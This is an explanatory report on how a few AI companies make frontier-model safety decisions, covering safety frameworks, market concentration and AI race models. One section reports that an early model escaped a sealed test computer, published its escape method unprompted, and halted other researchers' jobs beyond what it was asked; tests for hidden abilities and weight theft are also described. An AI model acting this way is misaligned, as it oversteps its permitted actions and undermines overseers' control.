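# Reliance on a few AI companies for humanity's safety, and the gap between AI competition and safety frameworks

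## Which decisions about AI safety are left to private companies?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train these models by running enormous quantities of text and other data through a neural network, on many thousands of specialised chips, until the network can write, reason, program and operate other software. Engineers don't program these abilities in one by one, so developers learn what a new model can do largely by trying it, and they discover some of its abilities late. Much of AI safety therefore depends on decisions about individual models, such as what to test, who gets access, when to sell the model and whether to stop developing it, and private companies make most of these decisions.

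These decisions matter most where the possible harm is catastrophic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published with the model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, gives two definitions of "catastrophic". Under the company's own policy, the word applies only to harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". The definition used for legal compliance is far broader and includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does a billion dollars of damage.

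People might misuse a model to make weapons or attack computer systems. Anthropic checks whether a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree produce a known chemical or biological weapon, and whether it could help expert-backed teams create a new one that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

Developers might also lose control of a misaligned model, one that pursues aims they did not intend, and be unable to correct it or shut it off. Nothing on that scale has happened, but there have been smaller failures. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

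The remaining danger is extreme concentration of power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a fully automated drone army, which might carry out an unlawful order that human soldiers may refuse. AI companies could themselves gain this kind of power, so leaving them to manage the risk creates a conflict of interest.

### Safety frameworks

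A safety framework is a company's published policy for finding and managing catastrophic risks from its own models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies with one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of that year. These frameworks usually include tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds that trigger stronger protection, security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers produced by training that are in effect the model), and responses ranging from restricted access to a pause.

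AI companies' safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments. In July 2023, seven companies pledged to the White House that they would test their models before release and protect unreleased model weights. Anthropic published its first framework that September. In May 2024, around the time of a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, define which risks they would consider intolerable, and hold back any model whose risks they could not keep below that threshold. States then began to make such commitments legally binding. California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act in 2025, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. These laws mainly require developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and many of the measures in the frameworks remain voluntary.

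### One model, from training to withdrawal

Anthropic documented the path of Claude Mythos Preview at length, so it is possible to see who decided what.

An AI company chooses whether to train a model, what data and how much computing power to use, and when to stop. No public body in the United States has to approve a training run. Outsiders get only an outline of these choices. Anthropic, for example, describes its training data as a proprietary mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text that other models generated.

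The next stage is internal deployment, when the company uses the model in its own operations. Outsiders see less of this stage than any other. Previously, Anthropic's staff started using each new model as soon as the tests run during training looked acceptable. Mythos Preview looked so strong in training that the company added a 24-hour block on using it in tools that let a model act on computers by itself. During the block, staff ran roughly a dozen sets of checks. They replayed a week of real coding requests, looked for signs that the model was hiding its abilities, and tried to get it to steal its own weights. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

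The checks missed the model's worst behaviour. Anthropic later observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with early versions of the model. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a sealed computer and message the researcher in charge. It did so, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. In another incident, a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation job, and it stopped everyone's similar jobs as well. The model did not gain access to its own weights in the escape test, and Anthropic found no hidden goal behind such acts, only reckless ways of finishing a task. But Anthropic concedes that it was "not aware of the level of risk" when it first began using these versions. Only its own research leaders had a formal say over that decision. The company published its account on 7 April, six weeks after internal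 use began.

The company also picks the tests, sets the thresholds and interprets the results for the formal risk assessment. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, including government bodies, to test for cyber, weapons, manipulation and loss-of-control risks, and took their findings into account. A company official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, makes the final determination. Personal judgement is playing a growing role, because many of the objectively scored tests had become too easy for the model and Anthropic had to rely on noisier evidence, such as performance trends and its own staff's impressions. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and that the risk from misalignment was very low but higher than for earlier models. The reasoning is public in the system card, but few outsiders can repeat the assessment because few have access to the model.

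Anthropic decided not to put the model on general sale after it proved extraordinarily good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of 7 April, names eleven partners that received access, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and all of them could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic was discussing the model's abilities with US officials, but it presents the restriction as its own decision. A footnote in the system card states that the choice "does not stem from" the requirements of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, so another company with the same framework could have chosen to release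 the model.

Anthropic has also decided who got access next. In June it added about 150 organisations, each of which had to meet its security requirements, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened three tiers of access for security professionals, who apply to the company. In September, OpenAI also reserved the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model for trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

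A company can withdraw a model as long as it controls the servers that run it. It cannot recall an open-weight model or control its use after release, because anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters. The most visible case of a government overruling a company also involved withdrawal. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all customers after a US export-control directive required it to cut off foreign nationals. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for businesses by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, covers the episode.

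AI companies disagree about whether an outside body should have a standing power to stop a release. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five of them. Anthropic wants a new agency that could block a dangerous model, and Microsoft proposed licences in 2023. Google would have developers certify their own models to a body that industry funds and government supervises. OpenAI favours a federal testing centre but does not address whether the centre could halt a release. Meta rejects any review before release.

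### What the public gets to know

Companies also decide how much to reveal about discoveries made with their models. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private and proves that they are genuine. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm in the statement and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's newer "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics.

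In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people now rely on, and publishing a method would give it to attackers before defenders could switch, so keeping it secret is easy to justify.

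The lack of detail makes it harder for everyone else to judge how worried to be. On 2 December, three US agencies announced that AI companies' discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day, the National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive government and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new encryption standards. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agency also told them to remove several encryption methods, some of them common on ordinary websites, without stating that anyone had broken or weakened them. A bank or a hospital cannot tell from this which of its own systems are weak, but it can watch what the companies that know more are doing. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward the switch of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027. A presidential order from June had set deadlines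 of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish.

### Judging badly, and having no right to judge

Critics of this arrangement often make two complaints without separating them: that companies will make bad decisions, and that companies shouldn't be making such decisions for everybody, even good ones. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and his co-author David Lie make both in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay published on Schneier on Security. They argue that Anthropic has limited staff, money and expertise, so it "will miss things", and that people "who never had a say" will bear the consequences.

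Decent evidence supports the first complaint. Anthropic itself says the 24-hour review missed what mattered most. Its choice of partners also had gaps. Schneier and Lie warned in April that about fifty organisations could not replace specialists in medical devices or industrial control systems, and in June Anthropic listed power, water and healthcare among the industries that its first group had not represented well. These gaps are weaker evidence than they seem, because hospitals use the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else and benefit when the big vendors patch first. A company can also overestimate a danger. Schneier and Lie point out that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's showcase results with smaller, public models, and that Anthropic had not published how often Mythos Preview raised false alarms. Without that figure, outsiders could not tell whether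 the restriction was prudent, excessive or too late.

The second complaint would apply even if Anthropic had picked exactly the right organisations in April. A water utility left off the list would still have had no vote on the choice, no way to appeal it and no way to remove the people who made it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, observed that a private company now had powerful means of attacking almost every well-known software project. Schneier and Lie credit Anthropic with trying to act responsibly, but still conclude that a for-profit corporation in a democracy should not be allowed to make this choice.

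Some critics both doubt that companies should have the authority to make these decisions and predict that commercial interest will distort their judgement. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes about the dangers. But he argues that a company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way, and that the industry should not shape its own regulation.

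Improving a company's judgement about safety and changing who has the authority to decide require different remedies. Better tests and more outside experts improve the company's judgement, but the company still makes the decisions. A statute or a public regulator moves that authority to the government, which could lead to worse decisions if officials know less than the engineers they overrule.

That last possibility is the main argument for leaving developers in charge. Amodei, borrowing from the economist Friedrich Hayek, argues that regulators often lack the information they need to weigh complicated trade-offs, so their rules end up both burdensome and ineffective. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people struggle to foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. He argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or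 how best to test for them, and that early legislation might have produced paperwork while missing the real dangers. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, Meta argues that delaying a release "even by a month" could make the United States lose its lead, and it offers to lend the government partly trained models and technical staff instead.

Both arguments come from interested parties, but the events of 2026 partly support the point about knowledge. Anthropic's staff recognised what Mythos Preview could do to the world's software. Researchers at two companies found the cryptographic weaknesses, and the government learned of them because the companies reported them.

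Companies have part of that advantage in knowledge because they choose what to publish. And Amodei no longer thinks the advantage settles the matter. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants mandatory testing by third parties, and he wants the government to have the power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks in any of four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing's engineers know their aircraft better than any official does, which is a good reason to consult them but doesn't give them the right to accept a risk on behalf of passengers. Boeing still needs the agency's certificate before an airline can fly passengers in a new model.

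## Why do so few companies build the most capable AI?

Anthropic and its rivals can make these decisions by themselves because hardly anyone else can build a frontier model. At the end of 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also run very large labs, and several Chinese developers are some months behind. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) found about 9,700 organisations in the wider industry, starting from 36 model developers and using software to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. Very few of these organisations train frontier models, and those that do rely on other companies for chips and often for data centres.

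### Models, compute, chips and revenue

Universities have almost stopped building notable models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from the university's AI institute, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies working alone made 87 and universities made one. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. These counts are weak evidence of who builds the most capable models, because a model can qualify by being historically significant or often cited, and all models count equally regardless of ability.

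Compute, the computing power used to train and run models, is a better guide. The research group Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that the five developers it covers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. OpenAI had 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These estimates are rough, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

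OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

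Competition authorities often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share and add up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. US agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's rounded figures for each of the five big owners, enough to calculate the index for compute ownership.

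| Owner | Million H100-equivalents | Share of about 20 million | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1 | 5% | 25 |
| These five | 14.25 | about 71% | 1,239 |

Other owners hold the remaining 29%. They add almost nothing to the index if they are all tiny, and about 140 if each is as large as Oracle. The index is therefore between 1,240 and 1,380, about the same as if seven or eight owners had equal shares, and well below the threshold for "highly concentrated".

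The answer depends on who counts as part of the market. The same sum is about 2,220 when it includes only the five developers' own use of compute. But the sum is at least 2,000 for any five firms, so that number mostly reflects the choice to count five.

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the whole supply chain on this index and concluded that public concern is focused on the wrong part of it. Use of frontier models scores only about 1,150 and cloud services 1,410. The figure for models comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many companies' models. In July 2026 no provider had as much as a fifth of the activity there. This is decent evidence that customers have plenty of choice. But the number of companies that could have built Claude Mythos Preview matters more for safety, and the index doesn't measure that.

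Akimitsu's argument is better supported for chips. Nvidia's designs supply over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's. TSMC also does about 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors to their memory, which gives that step a concentration index of 8,100. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make all the high-bandwidth memory, which has an index of 4,174. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, so that step has the maximum index of 10,000.

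Revenue is hard to compare across developers because Google's and Meta's labs are part of much larger businesses. Anthropic has published its accounts because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for the three months to September, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter, more than half its revenue, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its main computing suppliers, Amazon and Google, also develop their own models.

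### What keeps the number small

The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra have studied this market since *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023). According to Akimitsu's summary of their 2025 paper, economies of scale and scope in compute, data and talent make the market inherently prone to concentration. Economies of scale lower the cost per customer as the number of customers grows, and economies of scope let one investment serve several products. A general model can write software, summarise contracts and answer medical questions, so a start-up offering only one of these services competes with a rival that spreads its training costs over all of them.

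OpenAI's spending illustrates the scale effect. Epoch AI reports that the company committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion in 2025. About half of its 2025 compute went to research and training, and the rest to answering users' requests. The research and training compute, around $8 billion, would have cost the same however many people used the result. OpenAI has about a billion users, so that is about $8 per user. A rival that did the same research for 10 million users would have to recover about $800 from each.

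The cost of answering requests weakens the pull towards a single winner because it grows with the number of requests. A developer with twice the users needs roughly twice the chips to serve them. Ordinary software has much lower running costs and a stronger pull towards a single winner. AI's higher running costs may be part of why several frontier developers coexist and compete on price. Nolan notes that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million.

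Developers also have to pay for research again with each generation of models, and the cost keeps growing. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and in late 2026 it was spending at a rate of close to $40 billion a year. A newcomer could have matched the 2023 budget with a very large venture-capital investment, but would now need the kind of financing used to build power stations. A data centre that draws one gigawatt costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. At that price, the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would have cost over $70 billion to build.

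Money alone doesn't secure chips, though, because demand exceeds supply, and TSMC and the memory makers need years to add capacity. Electricity is short too. Akimitsu cites a typical wait of about five years to connect a new American power plant to the grid. In a shortage, buyers who can promise to pay years ahead have an advantage. Anthropic disclosed that computing capacity on short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its multi-year deals, and said this was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss in the third quarter. It has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, which is around 13 times its annual revenue at the third quarter's rate. Few suppliers would accept such a promise from a company without Anthropic's sales and its $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit.

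### Cloud partners

Before they had revenue on this scale, OpenAI and Anthropic got their chips through partnerships with cloud companies. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, studied three of these: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. By January 2025, when the FTC published the results, the partnerships had involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three cloud companies were also building their own models.

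In return, the cloud companies got "certain consultation, control, and exclusivity rights", according to the FTC staff report quoted in Investing.com's *FTC flags potential antitrust risks in big tech, AI partnerships* (2025). The staff also found that the partnerships gave the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others might not be able to get. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, warned that such deals could lock developers in and deprive start-ups of essential inputs.

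Without these partnerships, OpenAI and Anthropic would have struggled to pay for frontier training, and Google might have had fewer serious competitors. But the deals also mean that a developer can't easily reach the frontier without help from a handful of giant companies, several of which want to win the same market. Developers have become less dependent on any one partner since the study. OpenAI now rents from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic is building up its own dedicated infrastructure. SpaceX rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google, which compete with its own AI lab.

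### Talent, and AI that helps to build AI

Companies need more than chips to build the most capable AI. Microsoft has more AI compute than anyone except Google, yet Epoch AI judges that the labs inside Microsoft and Amazon are much less advanced than those at Google and Meta. Having people who know how to run a frontier training project presumably explains part of the difference. There is less evidence on talent than on compute, but MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025) lists engineering talent among the inputs that FTC staff thought AI partnerships might make harder for others to get. The leading developers can afford to hire this talent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI about $6.5 million, more than any other technology company in Forbes magazine's list of the world's 2,000 largest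 public companies. The leading developers can also offer researchers far more compute for their experiments than a university can.

A developer also gets to use its newest model first. Anthropic's staff were working with Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and most outsiders never got access. If a model speeds up its developer's research, the developer can finish the next model sooner, and that one may speed up research even more. The leading companies all have strong models of their own, so this feedback probably widens their lead over everyone else more than it widens the gaps between them. Using AI for research also makes compute more important relative to talent. An AI system that does a researcher's work needs chips to run on and more chips for its experiments, so a company with plenty of compute can in effect add research staff without hiring anyone.

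### Why older abilities spread

Chinese developers are the best evidence against the idea that only a few rich companies can build the most capable AI. Akimitsu counts 164 frontier models released in 2025, 79 from Chinese organisations and 68 from American ones. Stanford HAI uses a narrower list and counts 50 notable models from the United States and 30 from China, so it's unclear from these counts which country leads. But either Chinese total is surprisingly high for a country whose companies own about 5% of the world's AI compute, even allowing for smuggled chips and rented capacity. Many of the Chinese models are open-weight, and they accounted for about two thirds of the activity on OpenRouter in July 2026.

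The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months. Even models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card were a year or less behind on several benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*. Benchmarks may slightly understate the gap, since a trailing developer can see which tests its model needs to pass and train for them.

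Older abilities also become cheap quickly. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a study of what models cost to run, cites two earlier estimates. Cottier and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark performance may be falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance. Erol and colleagues found costs falling about 25-fold a year on one mathematics benchmark and about threefold on another. These figures cover the cost of using a model and exclude the cost of training a new one.

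Followers also save on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, and a smaller part to final training runs. Many experiments fail, and the first developer to attempt something has to pay for those failures. A developer that follows a year later knows that it is possible and often has some idea of how it was done, so it can skip many of the failed experiments. Leading companies have become more secretive, which should make it harder for followers to learn from them. Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

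The cost of building the most capable AI keeps rising, even though the cost of any fixed level of ability falls fast. At a tenfold annual decline, a task that costs $1,000 with today's best model would cost $100 in a year and $10 in two. Over the same two years, Anthropic's spending on compute would grow 16-fold if it kept quadrupling annually, as it has recently. By the time a smaller developer can match today's best models, the leading companies have built more capable ones.

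That pace can't last indefinitely. The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates used only about 30% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so their compute could grow faster than the world's total as they took a larger share. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of it, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's supply of chips, and annual investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion. If the leaders slowed down while the cost of copying them kept falling, their lead could shrink.

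A company's decision to hold back a dangerous ability therefore works only for a limited time. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight models catch up in hacking about as quickly as they have on general benchmarks, anyone could have a comparable tool by around spring 2027, and no company could withdraw it. The restriction may still be very useful, because software makers can fix many flaws in a year.

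Because its lead is short, a developer that stopped at its current model would soon be selling something that others give away, and Anthropic has $895 billion of commitments to meet.

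## Why does competition push companies to move faster than they think safe?

A company that delays a model to make it safer loses sales and some of its lead, but most of the benefit goes to other people, because a catastrophe would harm far more people than the company's owners. Economists call this an externality, meaning harm that falls on people other than those who cause it. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, however large the disaster.

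In an invented example, three equal companies compete for a market worth $1 trillion, and the winner takes all of it. One company could skip a three-month safety check, which would raise its chance of winning by 10 percentage points and the chance of a catastrophe by 1 point. The catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, including the loss of the company, which is worth $500 billion.

Skipping the check gives the company an expected gain of $100 billion (10% of $1 trillion) and an expected loss of $5 billion (1% of $500 billion), so the company comes out ahead on average. For the world, the expected loss is $1 trillion. The company's $100 billion gain doesn't offset any of that, because its rivals lose the same amount. Customers would get the product three months sooner, but that would have to be worth $1 trillion to them to justify the risk.

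The people who run AI companies would also suffer in a catastrophe, and several say they fear one, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks in purely financial terms. But each of them controls only their own company's share of the danger.

The company in the example has reason to hurry both because it ignores most of the damage and because it can take the prize from its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates these two forces in a model where three labs decide how much compute to use to make AI more capable. The labs start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three, and arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize.

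When the labs race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their joint profit, they take 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. The rule gives no weight to the public's losses, so even selfish labs would gain from it. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, but each lab still ignored the harm to its rivals, they would take 55 months with a 12% risk. If instead each lab counted all the hazard it created but still competed for the prize, the risk would be 33%. Competing for the prize and ignoring harm to rivals multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the hazard gives every private gain from speed three times as much weight.

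Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of the contest so that his racing labs would match it. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the direction of the effects is more believable than their size. In his model, if a rule made every lab use 25% of its compute for safety instead of 5%, the labs would respond by racing harder, and the risk would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

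### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work builds on a short model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

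A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who builds the safe AI, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. It compares two payoffs:

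- Overtaking is worth just under s − Δ, the chance that its own, less safe AI works.
- Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success.

The second team has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula.

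With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is 0.4, which makes the probability of disaster 0.6. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the second team, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and overtake. If enmity were 0.25, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the probability of disaster would fall to 0.2 even without better safety techniques. Doubling the lead to 0.4 would have the same effect, which is one argument for keeping a careful company in front.

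The model also produces a surprising result about information. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
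| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Disaster is least likely when teams know neither their own capabilities nor each other's. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close could lose its lead by being careful. Adding teams raises the risk of disaster, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own strength. In that case, a larger field makes a weak, reckless winner less likely.

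In most later models, risk rises with the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. In Gan's model, the risk is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. So having only a few frontier developers concentrates power over AI, but it may also make the race less reckless than it would be with a dozen.

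Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves a lot out. Its teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other. The team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, and the losers' systems do no harm. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) allows for races in which a small lead only improves the odds of winning. Races where small leads matter more are usually more dangerous. Information can raise or lower the risk in this version, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less. Today's AI market probably resembles a race where small leads matter less, since several developers sell similar models and customers can switch. Small leads could matter more if the first company to automate AI research pulled ahead of the others.

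### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In an assurance game, each player races only because it isn't sure the others would slow down if it did.

The same race can be either, depending on the stakes. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research institute RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries, but the arithmetic also applies to two companies. The first to build the technology gets A and the other gets B. At equal speeds, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the cautious one's chance of being first falls to x. If either races, both lose c because of the extra danger.

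Racing against a cautious rival therefore brings an extra reward of (0.5 − x)(A − B). When this reward exceeds c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is larger, it is an assurance game, which RAND calls a "coordination game". With invented values of A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.2, the extra reward is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8. The table gives one player's expected payoff.

| Shared cost and own choice | If the rival is cautious | If the rival races |
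|---|---|---|
| c = 1, cautious | 7 | 4.2 |
| c = 1, race | 7.8 | 6 |
| c = 3, cautious | 7 | 2.2 |
| c = 3, race | 5.8 | 4 |

If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1, a company does better by racing whatever its rival does. If the harm is set at 3, a company does better by being cautious when its rival is cautious, but still does better by racing when its rival races. Against a racing rival, the advantage of racing is 1.8 at either level of harm, because the rival has already exposed everyone to the danger. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends this to the extreme case, where players race no matter how large the catastrophe would be.

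The model's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that a second racer adds no danger, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. If a second reckless developer made a catastrophe much more likely, a developer could be better off holding back even when its rival didn't. In the example, this would require the second racer to add more than 1.8 to the shared cost.

Fear of rivals can keep companies racing to build a technology that they expect to do them more harm than good. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that this happens once the number of firms passes a critical level. Dropping out would not protect a firm from a catastrophe, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", as Dziuda says in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (2026). A chief executive can therefore sincerely warn about AI and still spend billions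 on building it.

The companies' statements mostly fit an assurance game. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international system that could limit the pace of development. They wrote that competitive pressure was too intense for any company to slow down alone, according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site summarising an Axios story. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing would be in everyone's interest. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for a slower pace and argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Within nine hours, the four biggest labs had all endorsed slowing down, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

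Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (2026), says that the companies seem to see a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither will slow down "without some assurance" that the other won't exploit it. He describes something closer to an assurance game, because in a true prisoner's dilemma a company has no reason to slow down even if its rival promises to.

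Statements are weak evidence, though, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its rivals to slow down and would have every reason to say it would join them. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading start-ups could in theory slow down at any time, but their proposals depend on mutual action and, to some extent, government regulation. Actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence. Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public, which is a sacrifice if the delay lasts. AI companies' share prices fell in the week after the September statements, so investors may have expected even a joint slowdown to cost money.

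In an assurance game, a joint agreement may need only a reliable way to check what rivals are doing, but in a prisoner's dilemma it also needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs. Some safety frameworks also make restraint conditional through competitor clauses, which make a company's precautions depend on what its rivals do.

### When companies can watch each other

Real companies can change speed and respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can race, slow down or pause at any moment. In the model, safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and a disaster is possible only while the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge.

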